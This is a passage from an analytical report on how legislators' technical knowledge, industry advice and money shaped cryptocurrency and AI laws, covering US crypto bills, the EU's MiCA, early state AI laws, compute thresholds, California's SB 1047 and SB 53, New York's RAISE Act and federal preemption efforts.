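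The act also bars issuers from paying interest, which reassured banks that feared losing deposits. One major issuer got around the ban almost immediately, advertising returns of 10 percent for lending out its coins through separate but affiliated entities. A legislator who understood how exchanges and issuers divide their business could have predicted this. Banks also had good reason to study the text, so it is unclear whether Congress missed the gap or settled for a ban that both banks and issuers could accept.

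The third bill, the CLARITY Act, again addressed market regulation and passed the House in July 2025. The Senate's version ran to more than 600 pages and gave the CFTC most of the oversight. Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase told NPR, in *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), that even people who hate cryptocurrency should want rules for it. Opponents replied that the industry wanted to write lenient rules into law. On September 15, 2026, a Senate motion to take up the bill got 49 of the 60 votes it needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026).

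Many Democrats had made their support conditional on ethics rules because Trump and his family had cryptocurrency businesses. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, and Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had proposed barring federal elected officials and judges from issuing coins and requiring them to sell related holdings or place those holdings in a blind trust. The White House had not responded by the week before the vote, according to Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026).

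Democrats also complained that the bill might let companies sell what amounts to stock as lightly regulated tokens. Daodu (2026) reports in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* that Lummis insists the text already covers anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security". In mid-November, Daodu thought the bill unlikely to pass before it expires on January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Banks and exchanges had already turned to the SEC and the CFTC for answers, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). Both agencies now have leaders friendlier to the industry than Gensler was, so the deadlock does not mean strict enforcement for now.

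### Contributions and Democratic votes

Republicans backed these bills almost unanimously, so there is little variation in their votes to explain. Democrats were divided, and Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Break Everything*, tried to explain the split. They counted $765 million in political money from the industry between 2021 and July 2025. They compared the votes of 212 House Democrats with the money each had received, the member's ideology, and the income and ethnicity of the district.

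In their model, each additional $1,000 was associated with 0.2 percent higher odds of voting for the GENIUS Act, where the odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. These increases compound, so an additional $100,000 was associated with about 22 percent higher odds. For a member otherwise equally likely to vote either way, the odds would rise from 1 to 1.22, and the chance of a yes vote from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

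| Contributions | Change in the odds | A 50% chance of voting yes becomes | A 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2% higher | 50.5% | 25.4% |
| $100,000 | 22% higher | 55% | 29% |
| $500,000 | 2.7 times as high | 73% | 48% |

More than half of the Democrats had received less than $10,000 and four in five less than $100,000, so the model predicts a very small difference for most of them. Ideology made a much larger difference. A member who stood 0.1 further to the right, on a scale from −1 to 1, had about 2.7 times the odds of voting yes, the same increase the model predicts for $500,000. The odds were also about 1.9 times as high when the share of a district's households earning over $200,000 was ten percentage points higher. For the CLARITY Act, the estimate for money was half as large and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

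None of this proves that money changed votes. Donors prefer politicians who already agree with them, as Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as a subsidy would predict, and the same pattern would appear if all the money had gone to members who had already made up their minds. The contributions are also counted through the end of July 2025, two weeks after the House voted, so some of the money may have been a reward. The model also leaves out committee seats. Members of the committee that handles finance receive more money from the industry and hear more about the subject, so part of the apparent effect of money could be the effect of information.

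The study could also understate the industry's power. A member who received no industry money but saw Brown lose might vote yes to avoid the same treatment, and that vote would count as evidence against an effect of money.

In an earlier study, Ferguson and two of his coauthors followed Democrats who had voted for the bank regulations of 2010. Each additional $100,000 they received from the financial industry went with 13.9 percent higher odds of later voting to weaken those regulations. Following the same people over time is a stronger design, and it could be repeated with cryptocurrency, though the vote totals suggest that few legislators may have switched. Ferguson and colleagues write that something changed among Democrats in 2025, when 78 voted for the CLARITY Act, more than double the number expected. But 71 had voted for a similar bill in 2024, before most of that year's election spending.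 The shift was clearer on the stablecoin bill, which 102 Democrats supported.

### The European regulation

The European Union passed one comprehensive law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, in 2023. The Commission had proposed it in September 2020. Its stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024 and the rest that December. The law requires exchanges and other service providers to have a license and stablecoin issuers to hold reserves. It also bars both groups from paying interest on stablecoins, whereas the American ban left out service providers.

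The EU regulation applies to businesses that serve customers and exempts services that are fully decentralized and have no intermediary. A separate 2023 directive, which requires cryptocurrency businesses to report their customers' transactions to tax authorities from 2026, also applies to businesses with customers. The EU therefore largely avoided the American mistake about miners. It spent more than two years on its regulation, while senators wrote the broker definition in a few weeks. One weakness of the regulation is that it does not say how decentralized a service must be to count as fully decentralized.

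Mining caused the sharpest dispute. Some members of the European Parliament wanted to bar coins that failed minimum environmental standards, which would in effect have ended the sale of bitcoin in the EU. The economic affairs committee rejected the proposal in March 2022. The final law instead requires issuers and service providers to disclose the coins' environmental impact.

Supporters of the limit understood the technology well enough to single out the feature that uses the electricity. Opponents were right that the EU cannot change how bitcoin works and that miners elsewhere would have carried on. Six months later, Ethereum switched to proof of stake and cut its electricity use by more than 99 percent. This showed that a large network could change its method, though Ethereum's developers had planned the switch for years. Both sides could have agreed on these facts and still voted as they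 did, because they disagreed about whether to give up a popular investment to save electricity. The industry also lobbied hard against the limit, so its defeat may not reflect legislators' own judgment alone.

### Knowledge, industry advice or money

The broker definition is the case that lack of knowledge explains best. The text covered people its drafters did not mean to cover, and every correction between 2021 and 2022 loosened it, which fits the view that ignorance makes law too strict. But haste mattered at least as much. The Treasury had listed rules on this kind of reporting in its plans since 2019, so people in government were working on the question before the senators wrote their version.

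The later votes are harder to blame on ignorance. Lummis, who owns bitcoin, is among the senators who know the most about cryptocurrency and is one of the industry's strongest allies. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat and accountant, has also followed cryptocurrency for years, but he wants to ban it. By 2026 the Senate was arguing about the president's businesses and about which agency should regulate cryptocurrency, and a technical briefing would not have settled either dispute.

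Industry advice and industry money are difficult to separate because the same companies supplied both. The advice about miners in 2021 was accurate, but in 2022 the advice came from a man who was committing fraud, and legislators without independent experts could not reliably tell the difference in advance. The evidence on money shows a correlation, which is modest for most members. The evidence on wealthy constituents is also ambiguous, since the same study found more support in districts with more Hispanic residents. The researchers suggest that some members there believed the promise of cheaper transfers to relatives abroad. In-house analysts could have studied fees before the vote to check whether stablecoins deliver those savings.

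## The first state AI laws, 2019 to 2022

It is hard to tell what legislators' knowledge contributed to Congress's votes on the main cryptocurrency bills, because cryptocurrency companies had already spent heavily on elections. State legislators took up AI under simpler conditions from 2019 to 2022, when AI companies had little experience of lobbying the states and neither party had a settled position on the technology.

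ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so state legislators in this period were mostly dealing with software that scored people or recognized faces. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) lists 19 AI measures that states enacted from 2019 to 2022, leaving out laws on self-driving cars and general data privacy. Only six regulated AI. The rest mostly promoted it, set up a body to study it or assigned a state agency to oversee it.

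### Emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021 two political scientists, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, tested what would interest state legislators in AI. Working with a nonpartisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislative offices about AI and invited them to a webinar. Each office got one of six versions at random. Some versions told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. Some emails stressed technological competition and others ethics. A control group received only the think tank's background and a link to its website.

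*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) counted a legislator's office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control email and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that either worked better. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition.

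Legislative offices responded more in states that had not yet passed an AI law, which suggests that newcomers to the issue wanted to learn. But they also responded more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. The legislatures with the least information of their own were therefore harder to reach, which Schiff and Schiff call a dilemma.

A click shows interest, but not whether the member or an aide clicked, what that person learned, or how the member would vote. Someone who read about Williams's arrest might want to ban facial recognition or think the police had misused a useful tool. Zelizer's study of briefings, by contrast, measured cosponsorship and votes on particular bills. Attention and support can even move in opposite directions. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe et al., 2021) found that stories can lower state legislators' support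 for early childcare policies. Stories do seem to attract attention on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five trials on substance use, although the team emailed only legislators who already championed the issue.

If stories draw attention as well as facts do, anyone with a vivid case can interest a legislature in AI, even if the case is not typical. Technical expertise may matter more at the next stage, writing the bill.

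### What 129 offices said about regulation

In December 2021 the two researchers and Robin Jacobson also invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Those who answered probably care about AI more than their colleagues do. Nobody from California or Texas took part, and Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

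Asked to choose between two statements, about 65 percent of survey respondents chose the one that said waiting was too risky and regulation should start now. The other said it was too soon to regulate because "we don't know enough about it yet". The parties did not differ significantly on timing, but they differed more over what the government should do.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
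| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of AI in policing outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

These percentages come from only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even with a random sample of this size, the true gap on formal regulation could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points. But surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023 point the same way. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that the parties disagreed more about policy than about AI's effects.

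Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support legislation to increase the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Legislators who want a small government may see public experts as the start of a new regulator. The question was about government in general, so Republicans might still welcome technical staff who worked for the legislature. They also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups policymakers should listen to, which may make them more open to industry framing. Both parties ranked academics second on average on AI's ethical and social effects.

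The survey asked legislators how much they had heard about AI, from "nothing at all" to "a lot", and whether they had worked on AI policy. Neither the article nor its appendices relate these answers to policy preferences, so they don't show whether legislators who knew more about AI wanted stricter or looser rules. One appendix looks for patterns across 12 other questions among the 91 legislators who answered them all. The main division was between enthusiasm for innovation and concern for ethics and regulation, and it had little to do with party. Having heard a lot about AI is also a weak measure of knowing how it works.

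### Idaho's test for bias

In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on pretrial risk assessment tools, which score defendants on factors linked to missing court or committing a new crime. Judges use the scores in setting bail. In MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, the bill's sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, said he became interested after news reports about bias. He wrote in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that he had drafted the bill using suggestions from a professor named Wexler.

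Idaho's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have barred the state and its local governments from using a tool until tests had shown it to be "free of bias". The tool had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for people in legally protected groups and for everyone else, and its errors had to be balanced between the two groups.

Those two conditions can conflict. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 defendants in group A would miss court, compared with 200 of every 1,000 in group B. In both groups, a tool flags 70 percent of those who would miss court and wrongly flags 20 percent of those who would appear, so its errors are balanced. In group A it flags 400 people, of whom 280 (70 percent) would miss court. In group B it flags 300, of whom 140 (47 percent) would. If "predict successfully" means that a flag turns out to be right, the tool fails. Computer scientists had proved by 2016 that no tool can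 meet both conditions when the groups' rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly.

Legislators argued over whether such a test was feasible, and a computer science professor who testified played a key part in the debate, according to Jacobson and colleagues. Mark Manweiler, speaking for Idaho's criminal defense attorneys, raised objections unrelated to statistics. He called bias in the tools a theoretical problem and said the existing bail system was already unfair to people without money. The bill barely got out of committee, and Chaney agreed to change it.

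The final version of Idaho's pretrial risk assessment law, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), does not require a bias test. It requires everything used to build or validate a tool to be open to the public, and it lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. The final votes were 33–0 in the Senate and 60–0 in the House (LegiScan, *ID H0118*, 2019). EPIC called it the first state law of its kind in *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019).

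The amendments removed a bias test that tools probably could not pass, but they also strengthened the disclosure rules. The original text barred companies from claiming trade secrets in criminal cases, and the final text extends this to civil cases. It also covers policies on how officials use a tool, which the original did not mention. The bias test may not have been a mistake. Chaney told MuckRock that he would rather eliminate the tools than use biased ones, so he could have accepted the result if no tool passed.

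The bail industry also helped write the bill. Jeff Clayton, who was central to drafting and amending it, led the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds and lose business when judges release defendants without requiring money. The coalition later featured Chaney on its website. In JURIST's *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (2019), Clayton argued for the bill and said that the tools did little to reduce pretrial jailing. The companies he represented had reason to want strict rules for the tools, as established firms often do for their rivals. Some academics shared Clayton's complaint about secrecy, which made it more believable.

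### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois passed a law in 2019 that requires employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to evaluate their video interviews. The House committee approved it without debate, and Chamber of Commerce representatives registered their support. Notifying applicants does not show them whether the software evaluates people well. Mary Flowers, a Democratic representative, worried that the law would give employers cover to use such systems without addressing racial discrimination.

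Two years later the legislature added a rule that employers who rely only on AI to decide whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended this as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. The 2019 law may have passed easily because it required so little. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of agreement a "pseudo-consensus" that may not last once legislators propose stronger rules.

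Colorado provides the study's best comparison of bills with and without independent experts. In 2021 it passed a law that prohibits discrimination by insurers' algorithms and requires insurers to test their own systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified, and the vote split along party lines. An academic could have been useful, because insurers that do not record their customers' race must estimate it before they can test for racial discrimination.

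In 2022 Colorado stopped its police forces and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition systems while a working group studied the subject. Six academics supported the bill, and the only witnesses who opposed it were from a security industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Some Republicans voted for the bill, including vocal opponents of the insurance law.

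The academics may have persuaded them, but the two bills differed in other ways. Insurers were an established lobby and objected together, while the police were divided, and a representative of the police chiefs' association supported the pause. Republicans may also find it easier to limit a government's use of a technology than a company's. Agreement among all six academics at a hearing may reflect who was invited or chose to come, rather than what the whole field thinks.

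The study includes only bills that became law, so it cannot show how often legislators dropped an AI bill because nobody could explain the technology to them. Dropping such bills is how legislators' ignorance would keep regulation loose.

### Party, jobs and inflation

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, found 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. States were less likely to pass an AI bill when unemployment was high. The researchers suspect legislators feared that taking up AI in hard times would make them look indifferent to lost jobs. States were also less likely to pass one when inflation was high, but the researchers used the national rate, which has only one value a year, so this result could reflect anything else that changed from year to year.

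They also modeled individual legislators' votes. On bills to protect consumers from AI, they estimate a 99.8 percent chance of a yes vote for a Democrat and an 84 percent chance for an otherwise similar Republican. Conservatives were also less likely to vote yes. On other AI bills, most of which promoted economic growth, neither party nor ideology made a clear difference. Votes on AI were less partisan than other votes at first, but by 2022 they were more partisan than average.

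The study did not measure what legislators knew. Its nearest substitute is an index of each legislature's staff, session length and pay, which had no statistically significant connection with passing AI laws. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Members of the committee that handled a consumer protection bill were about four percentage points more likely to vote for it. They had probably heard more about it than their colleagues, but they may also have joined the committee because they cared about the subject. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences among bills.

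Research on this scale also relies on short summaries of laws. Parinandi and colleagues describe Idaho's law as a ban on biased algorithms, although the legislature had removed that provision.

By 2026, 31 states had tried to make up for their lack of expertise by asking a committee to study AI, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The 18 committees that had published reports emphasized AI's benefits more than its risks, which they often discussed only briefly.

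## Laws on advanced AI, from 2023 to 2026

The early state AI laws mostly covered software built for a single job. ChatGPT drew legislators' attention to general-purpose models, which one company trains and millions of people use for writing, programming, chemistry questions and much else. A rule about a single use misses most of what such a model can do. Legislators who wanted to regulate the models themselves had to decide which ones were powerful enough to cover, but there was no agreed way to measure that. Most chose to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

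### Why legislators count operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them as the model works through text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training an ordinary model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 followed by 24 zeros.

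A compute threshold is the number of these operations above which a legal rule applies. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden ordered companies in October 2023 to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and the sponsors of the main federal bills adopted its threshold. Llama 3.1's training compute falls between the two thresholds, so only the European one covers it.

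Reaching the American figure of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million on Nvidia H100s, chips widely used for training, at $2 an hour for each chip. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a cluster of 25,000 performs 10^19 a second and needs about 116 days.

Legislators like the measure partly because this link to cost spares universities and small companies. A developer also knows how much computing it will use before training starts, whereas tests of what a model can do come later and depend on the tester's skill. Models trained with more computing have also generally been more capable. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the measure as a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection, but they did not think it could measure risk by itself.

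The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, and the draft sorted AI systems by use. Parliament and the member governments added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter treatment, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral. The compromise reached that December put modest paperwork duties on nearly all general-purpose models and reserved heavier duties for those above the threshold, which few models had passed. The three governments had plenty of technical advice, and they also wanted national companies that could compete with American ones.

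### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to three. If the rate holds, the performance developers can reach while staying under a threshold of 10^26 operations will rise as follows.

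| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million |

The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the figure after two years could be anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. The estimate also rests on tests of how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

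In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, although DeepSeek had trained the underlying model with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation) or let a finished model work longer on each question. Both methods raise performance without adding much to the number of training operations.

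A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because companies spend more on computing every year. Iyngkaran Kumar and Sam Manning projected in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. The threshold can therefore come to cover many unremarkable models while missing some dangerous ones. Sara Hooker, then a research head at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computing and risk was too uncertain for such rules to work as intended.

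Legislators knew about this, and most of the laws include a way to change the number. The European Commission can move its threshold and can also designate individual models below it. California's law requires annual recommendations on whether to update the definitions. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill and the main one in Congress, would set the threshold at 10^26 operations, including any that the developer uses for later fine-tuning. An official in the Commerce Department would review the number at least every two years, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but could only raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because they let less computing produce the same capability, so the official would have to consider advances that he or she often could not act on.

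Ignorance does not seem to explain this, since the bill's chief sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. The sponsors may have wanted to assure small companies that a regulator could never bring them under the law. Congress could still lower the number, but only by passing another statute.

Some scholars think legislators should not try to write such definitions. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that no legislature can gather the scattered, fast-changing information that good AI rules would need, and that the largest technology companies end up shaping rules meant to restrain them. He would rely on general laws about negligence, fraud and contracts, which courts can apply to new products. On this view, technical staff would help little, because even experts cannot predict how the technology will develop. But courts usually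 act after someone has suffered harm, and supporters of AI safety laws fear harm too large for a lawsuit to repair. The dispute depends largely on how likely such a catastrophe is, and computer scientists disagree about that too.

### California's first bill and the scientists' split

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco and a lawyer, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three outside groups formally proposed it, among them an arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. Specialists supplied the strict rules, as they had for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Critics pointed out that the center's director had co-founded a company that tested AI models for safety and might gain from the bill, and he gave up his stake.

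The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. They would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

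Leading AI scientists disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks, supported it, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image collection ImageNet helped start the current wave of AI, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain.

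Supporters and opponents hardly disagreed about how the models work. Opponents thought that catastrophe was remote and that the bill would burden people who build on free, downloadable models. Li argued that outside developers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off. She was partly wrong about the reach of the shutdown duty, because the text limited it to copies the developer controlled. Her argument that developers cannot foresee every use of a model they give away was stronger. Supporters answered that the companies had already voluntarily promised most of the bill's safety measures.

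Interests only partly explain the split. LeCun worked for Meta, which gives models away, Ng invested in AI startups and Li was founding one. Hinton had left Google the year before, and Bengio worked at a university. But Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in support. Under Crawford and Sobel's model, the employees' warning deserves some weight because many of them were contradicting their employers.

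Legislators could check a claim about encryption by asking almost any cryptographer. With advanced AI, an independent adviser could have explained the technology perfectly, and legislators would still have had to choose between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who disagreed about its risks.

In August the Assembly's appropriations committee loosened the bill, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. The committee dropped a proposed state agency, limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred and protected people who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

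Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main argument was technical: a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this was a reason to regulate more models.

### The expert group and SB 53

Newsom asked Li and two other scholars, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court, to lead a working group. In its final report, in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders have a way to test developers' claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that companies report dangerous incidents. It also advised combining compute thresholds with other measures.

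Wiener used much of this in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. By then, New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after the sponsors agreed to align most of it with California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus costly distilled copies | Largely California's definition |
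| Who has the fullest duties | All covered developers | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those that spent over $100 million on training | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
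| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | A share of the model's computing cost | $1 million per violation | $30 million | $3 million |

SB 53 dropped every duty that could have stopped a release. It kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations, the published safety plan, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. It added requirements for a report on each new model and confidential summaries of the risks from models a company uses only internally.

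The working group gave the legislature better information and a law that could pass, but Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't explain the result. He had objected that the bill ignored small models, but SB 53 ignores them too, and its revenue test leaves out even more developers. SB 53 also dropped the restrictions that companies had fought hardest, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. The group's leaders included a prominent opponent of SB 1047 and its scope was disclosure and evidence, so the choice of experts also influenced the outcome. It appears that the experts improved the law's disclosure provisions after Newsom and the industry had already narrowed what it could require.

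### New York and the other states

Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes, has a master's degree in computer science and once worked for the data company Palantir. The version of the act that first passed, in June 2025, covered models distilled from a large one if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24, the smaller model may keep many of the larger one's abilities, and California's count could miss it. A sponsor who did not know how developers make small models would probably not have thought to include this clause.

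Bores had less control over how strict New York's law was. After heavy lobbying by technology companies, Hochul's changes cut the largest fine by 90% and removed the ban on releasing risky models. The law still requires faster incident reports than California's, allows rulemaking, and requires companies to file ownership information with the state.

When Bores ran for Congress, a political committee called Leading the Future made him its first target. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, which also helped fund the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. The committee planned to spend many millions on advertising to defeat him, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, so the AI industry has funded both sides, though more of its money goes to opposing state laws.

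Republican legislators with technical backgrounds have sponsored AI laws too. Giovanni Capriglione, who studied physics, wrote Texas's 2025 AI law. His first draft would have imposed broad duties on companies that use AI for important decisions. After businesses and conservative groups objected, he replaced it with a much narrower version that mostly bans AI systems built with harmful intent.

In 2026, Illinois legislators went further than California by passing SB 315, a bill that requires independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how Virginia legislators considered licensing private organizations to check developers' safety claims but chose a study instead.

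Few of the states' many AI bills are about advanced models. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Winters and Weiland's *Debunking The Deregulators* counted 1,065 active bills in 2025, of which 219 became law. The two write for the Consumer Federation of America, which opposes preemption, but their counts come from a university database. States that Trump had won passed 136 of their 448 bills (30 percent), and the other states passed 83 of 617 (13 percent). A narrower list of bills that regulate private companies in general had only 56 entries, six of which had passed.

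### Congress and the state-law moratorium

The House set up a task force on AI in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Obernolte, a Republican who had also founded a video game company, led it with Ted Lieu, the Democrat with a computing degree who had opposed police access to encrypted data. The task force published a report that December with 89 recommendations. It favored building on existing agencies over passing one large new law, and mainly asked for more study of whether federal law should replace state AI laws.

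Five months later, House Republicans added a moratorium to their budget bill that would bar states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, with some exceptions. The bill had no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. Axios (2025) reported that Obernolte defended the moratorium in committee.

Ron De Jesus, a privacy officer writing for IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, said that the moratorium had been drafted with little input from technical experts and was part of a pattern of lawmakers deciding matters they do not fully understand. That criticism does not fit Obernolte, who understood AI better than almost anyone else in the House. It may fit some who voted with him, though they often lacked time rather than understanding. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known the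 moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no. Like the West Virginia legislators who approved the wrong raise for teachers, she needed someone to read the text. The House had passed the bill 215–214, so her vote could have defeated it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, negotiated a shorter, five-year pause with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She then withdrew her support and moved to strike the whole provision. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had objected to it. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025.

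Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered attaching the language to the annual defense bill but dropped the idea in December. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot repeal those laws by itself.

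### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte next worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a draft of the Great American AI Act, nearly 270 pages long, to get comments before introducing it, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The draft took most of its safety rules from California and New York, as the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows. It used a threshold of 10^26 operations, required published safety plans, and gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives were in danger. It also added a requirement that California had dropped, under which large developers would have to hire a licensed private organization every six months to judge whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. In return, states would be barred from regulating the development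 of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people sell and use AI.

That division is hard to apply because training, testing and release are not separate stages. For example, a state law that stops chatbots from encouraging self-harm regulates a product on sale, but if a company can reliably comply only by retraining the model, it could argue that the law regulates development. Courts would have to settle many such cases. An engineer advising Congress could have explained this problem but could not have removed it.

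Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which nevertheless described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

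On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. It would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor. Outside organizations would assess risks only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a question about values as much as engineering.

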